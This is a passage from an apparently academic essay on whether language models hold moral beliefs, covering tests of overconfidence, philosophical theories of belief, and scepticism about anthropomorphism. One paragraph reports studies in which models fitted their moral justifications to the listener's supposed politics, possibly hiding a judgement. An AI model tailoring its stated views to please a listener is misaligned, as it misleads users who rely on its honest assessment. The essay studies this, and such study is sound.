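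The measurements do not yet show whether Claude meets this aim. The studies of stability and reasons tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are older than the document. Zhu and Lazar tested the later Claude Opus 4.6 on its ability to list considerations, but this reveals little about how confident it is in a conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to repeat its verdicts does not show overconfidence either, because a model only slightly inclined towards a verdict may still give it almost every time.

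MacAskill and colleagues test for overconfidence by looking at changes of mind, and their test is easier to apply to a model than to a person. Researchers could ask Claude for its credence that the narrator was at fault, then retell the story from another point of view and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the credence fell from 0.95 to 0.1, the model would have been far too confident in at least one answer. If it fell from 0.6 to 0.45, the verdict would still flip, but the model would have been suitably unsure both times. Existing tests that record only the verdict cannot distinguish these two cases.

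### Reasons for and against ascribing beliefs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for ascribing beliefs and desires to language agents by going through philosophers' theories of these states. Dispositionalists think that believing something means being disposed to act, and perhaps to reason, in certain ways. Interpretationists think that an agent has a belief if ascribing it makes good sense of the agent's behaviour. On most theories of either kind, the language agent that plans a party in the simulated town of Smallville has beliefs. Some dispositionalists also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, and on their view a language agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline case of a believer.

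Evaluative beliefs are harder to fit into this argument than factual ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines believing P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. This works for "the message is urgent", because the message's urgency affects which act gets the robot what it wants. But suppose the robot wants only prompt deliveries. Waking the guest satisfies that desire equally well whether or not waking her is bad, so nothing the robot does could show that it believes waking her is bad. The definition can pick out an evaluative belief only if the agent also wants to do what is good. Ridge needed the same general desire to explain how moral certitude affects action. Training may have given a language model something like this desire, but that claim would need its own evidence.

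Sceptics doubt that fluent answers are evidence of belief. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue for separating what a system can visibly do from claims about the capacities behind it. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text, as people see faces in clouds. They hold that each psychological description of a machine needs evidence about the particular capacity, not that all such descriptions are mistaken.

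*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, concludes that test results do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. It cites work in which models fitted their moral justifications to whatever political identity the prompt suggested, and other work that found low consistency in their moral answers. An answer that changes with the listener's supposed politics suggests that the model is adapting to the listener rather than stating a belief, though the model might also have a judgement and hide it.

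The experiments on hidden states answer part of the sceptics' challenge by showing that the evaluation depends on parts of the model. Liga and colleagues could remove ten attention heads and measure how much of the evaluation disappeared. However, they used models with at most 14 billion parameters and gave them bare phrases to complete, so the results may not hold for the larger models that people talk to. Outside researchers cannot inspect the leading closed models in this way. The studies above tested the newest closed models they covered, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only on listing reasons, and developers have released newer models since.

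A model may also have evaluative beliefs about some things and not others, so it may be a mistake to ask whether it has them in general. If a model prefers comforting a crying child to mocking one, uses the same internal processes each time, and keeps its preference when the wording changes, it has something that functions much like a belief that mocking the child is bad. The same model may blame one flatmate for a quarrel when it explains its reasoning first and the other when it gives its verdict first. In that case, it probably has no settled judgement about the quarrel.
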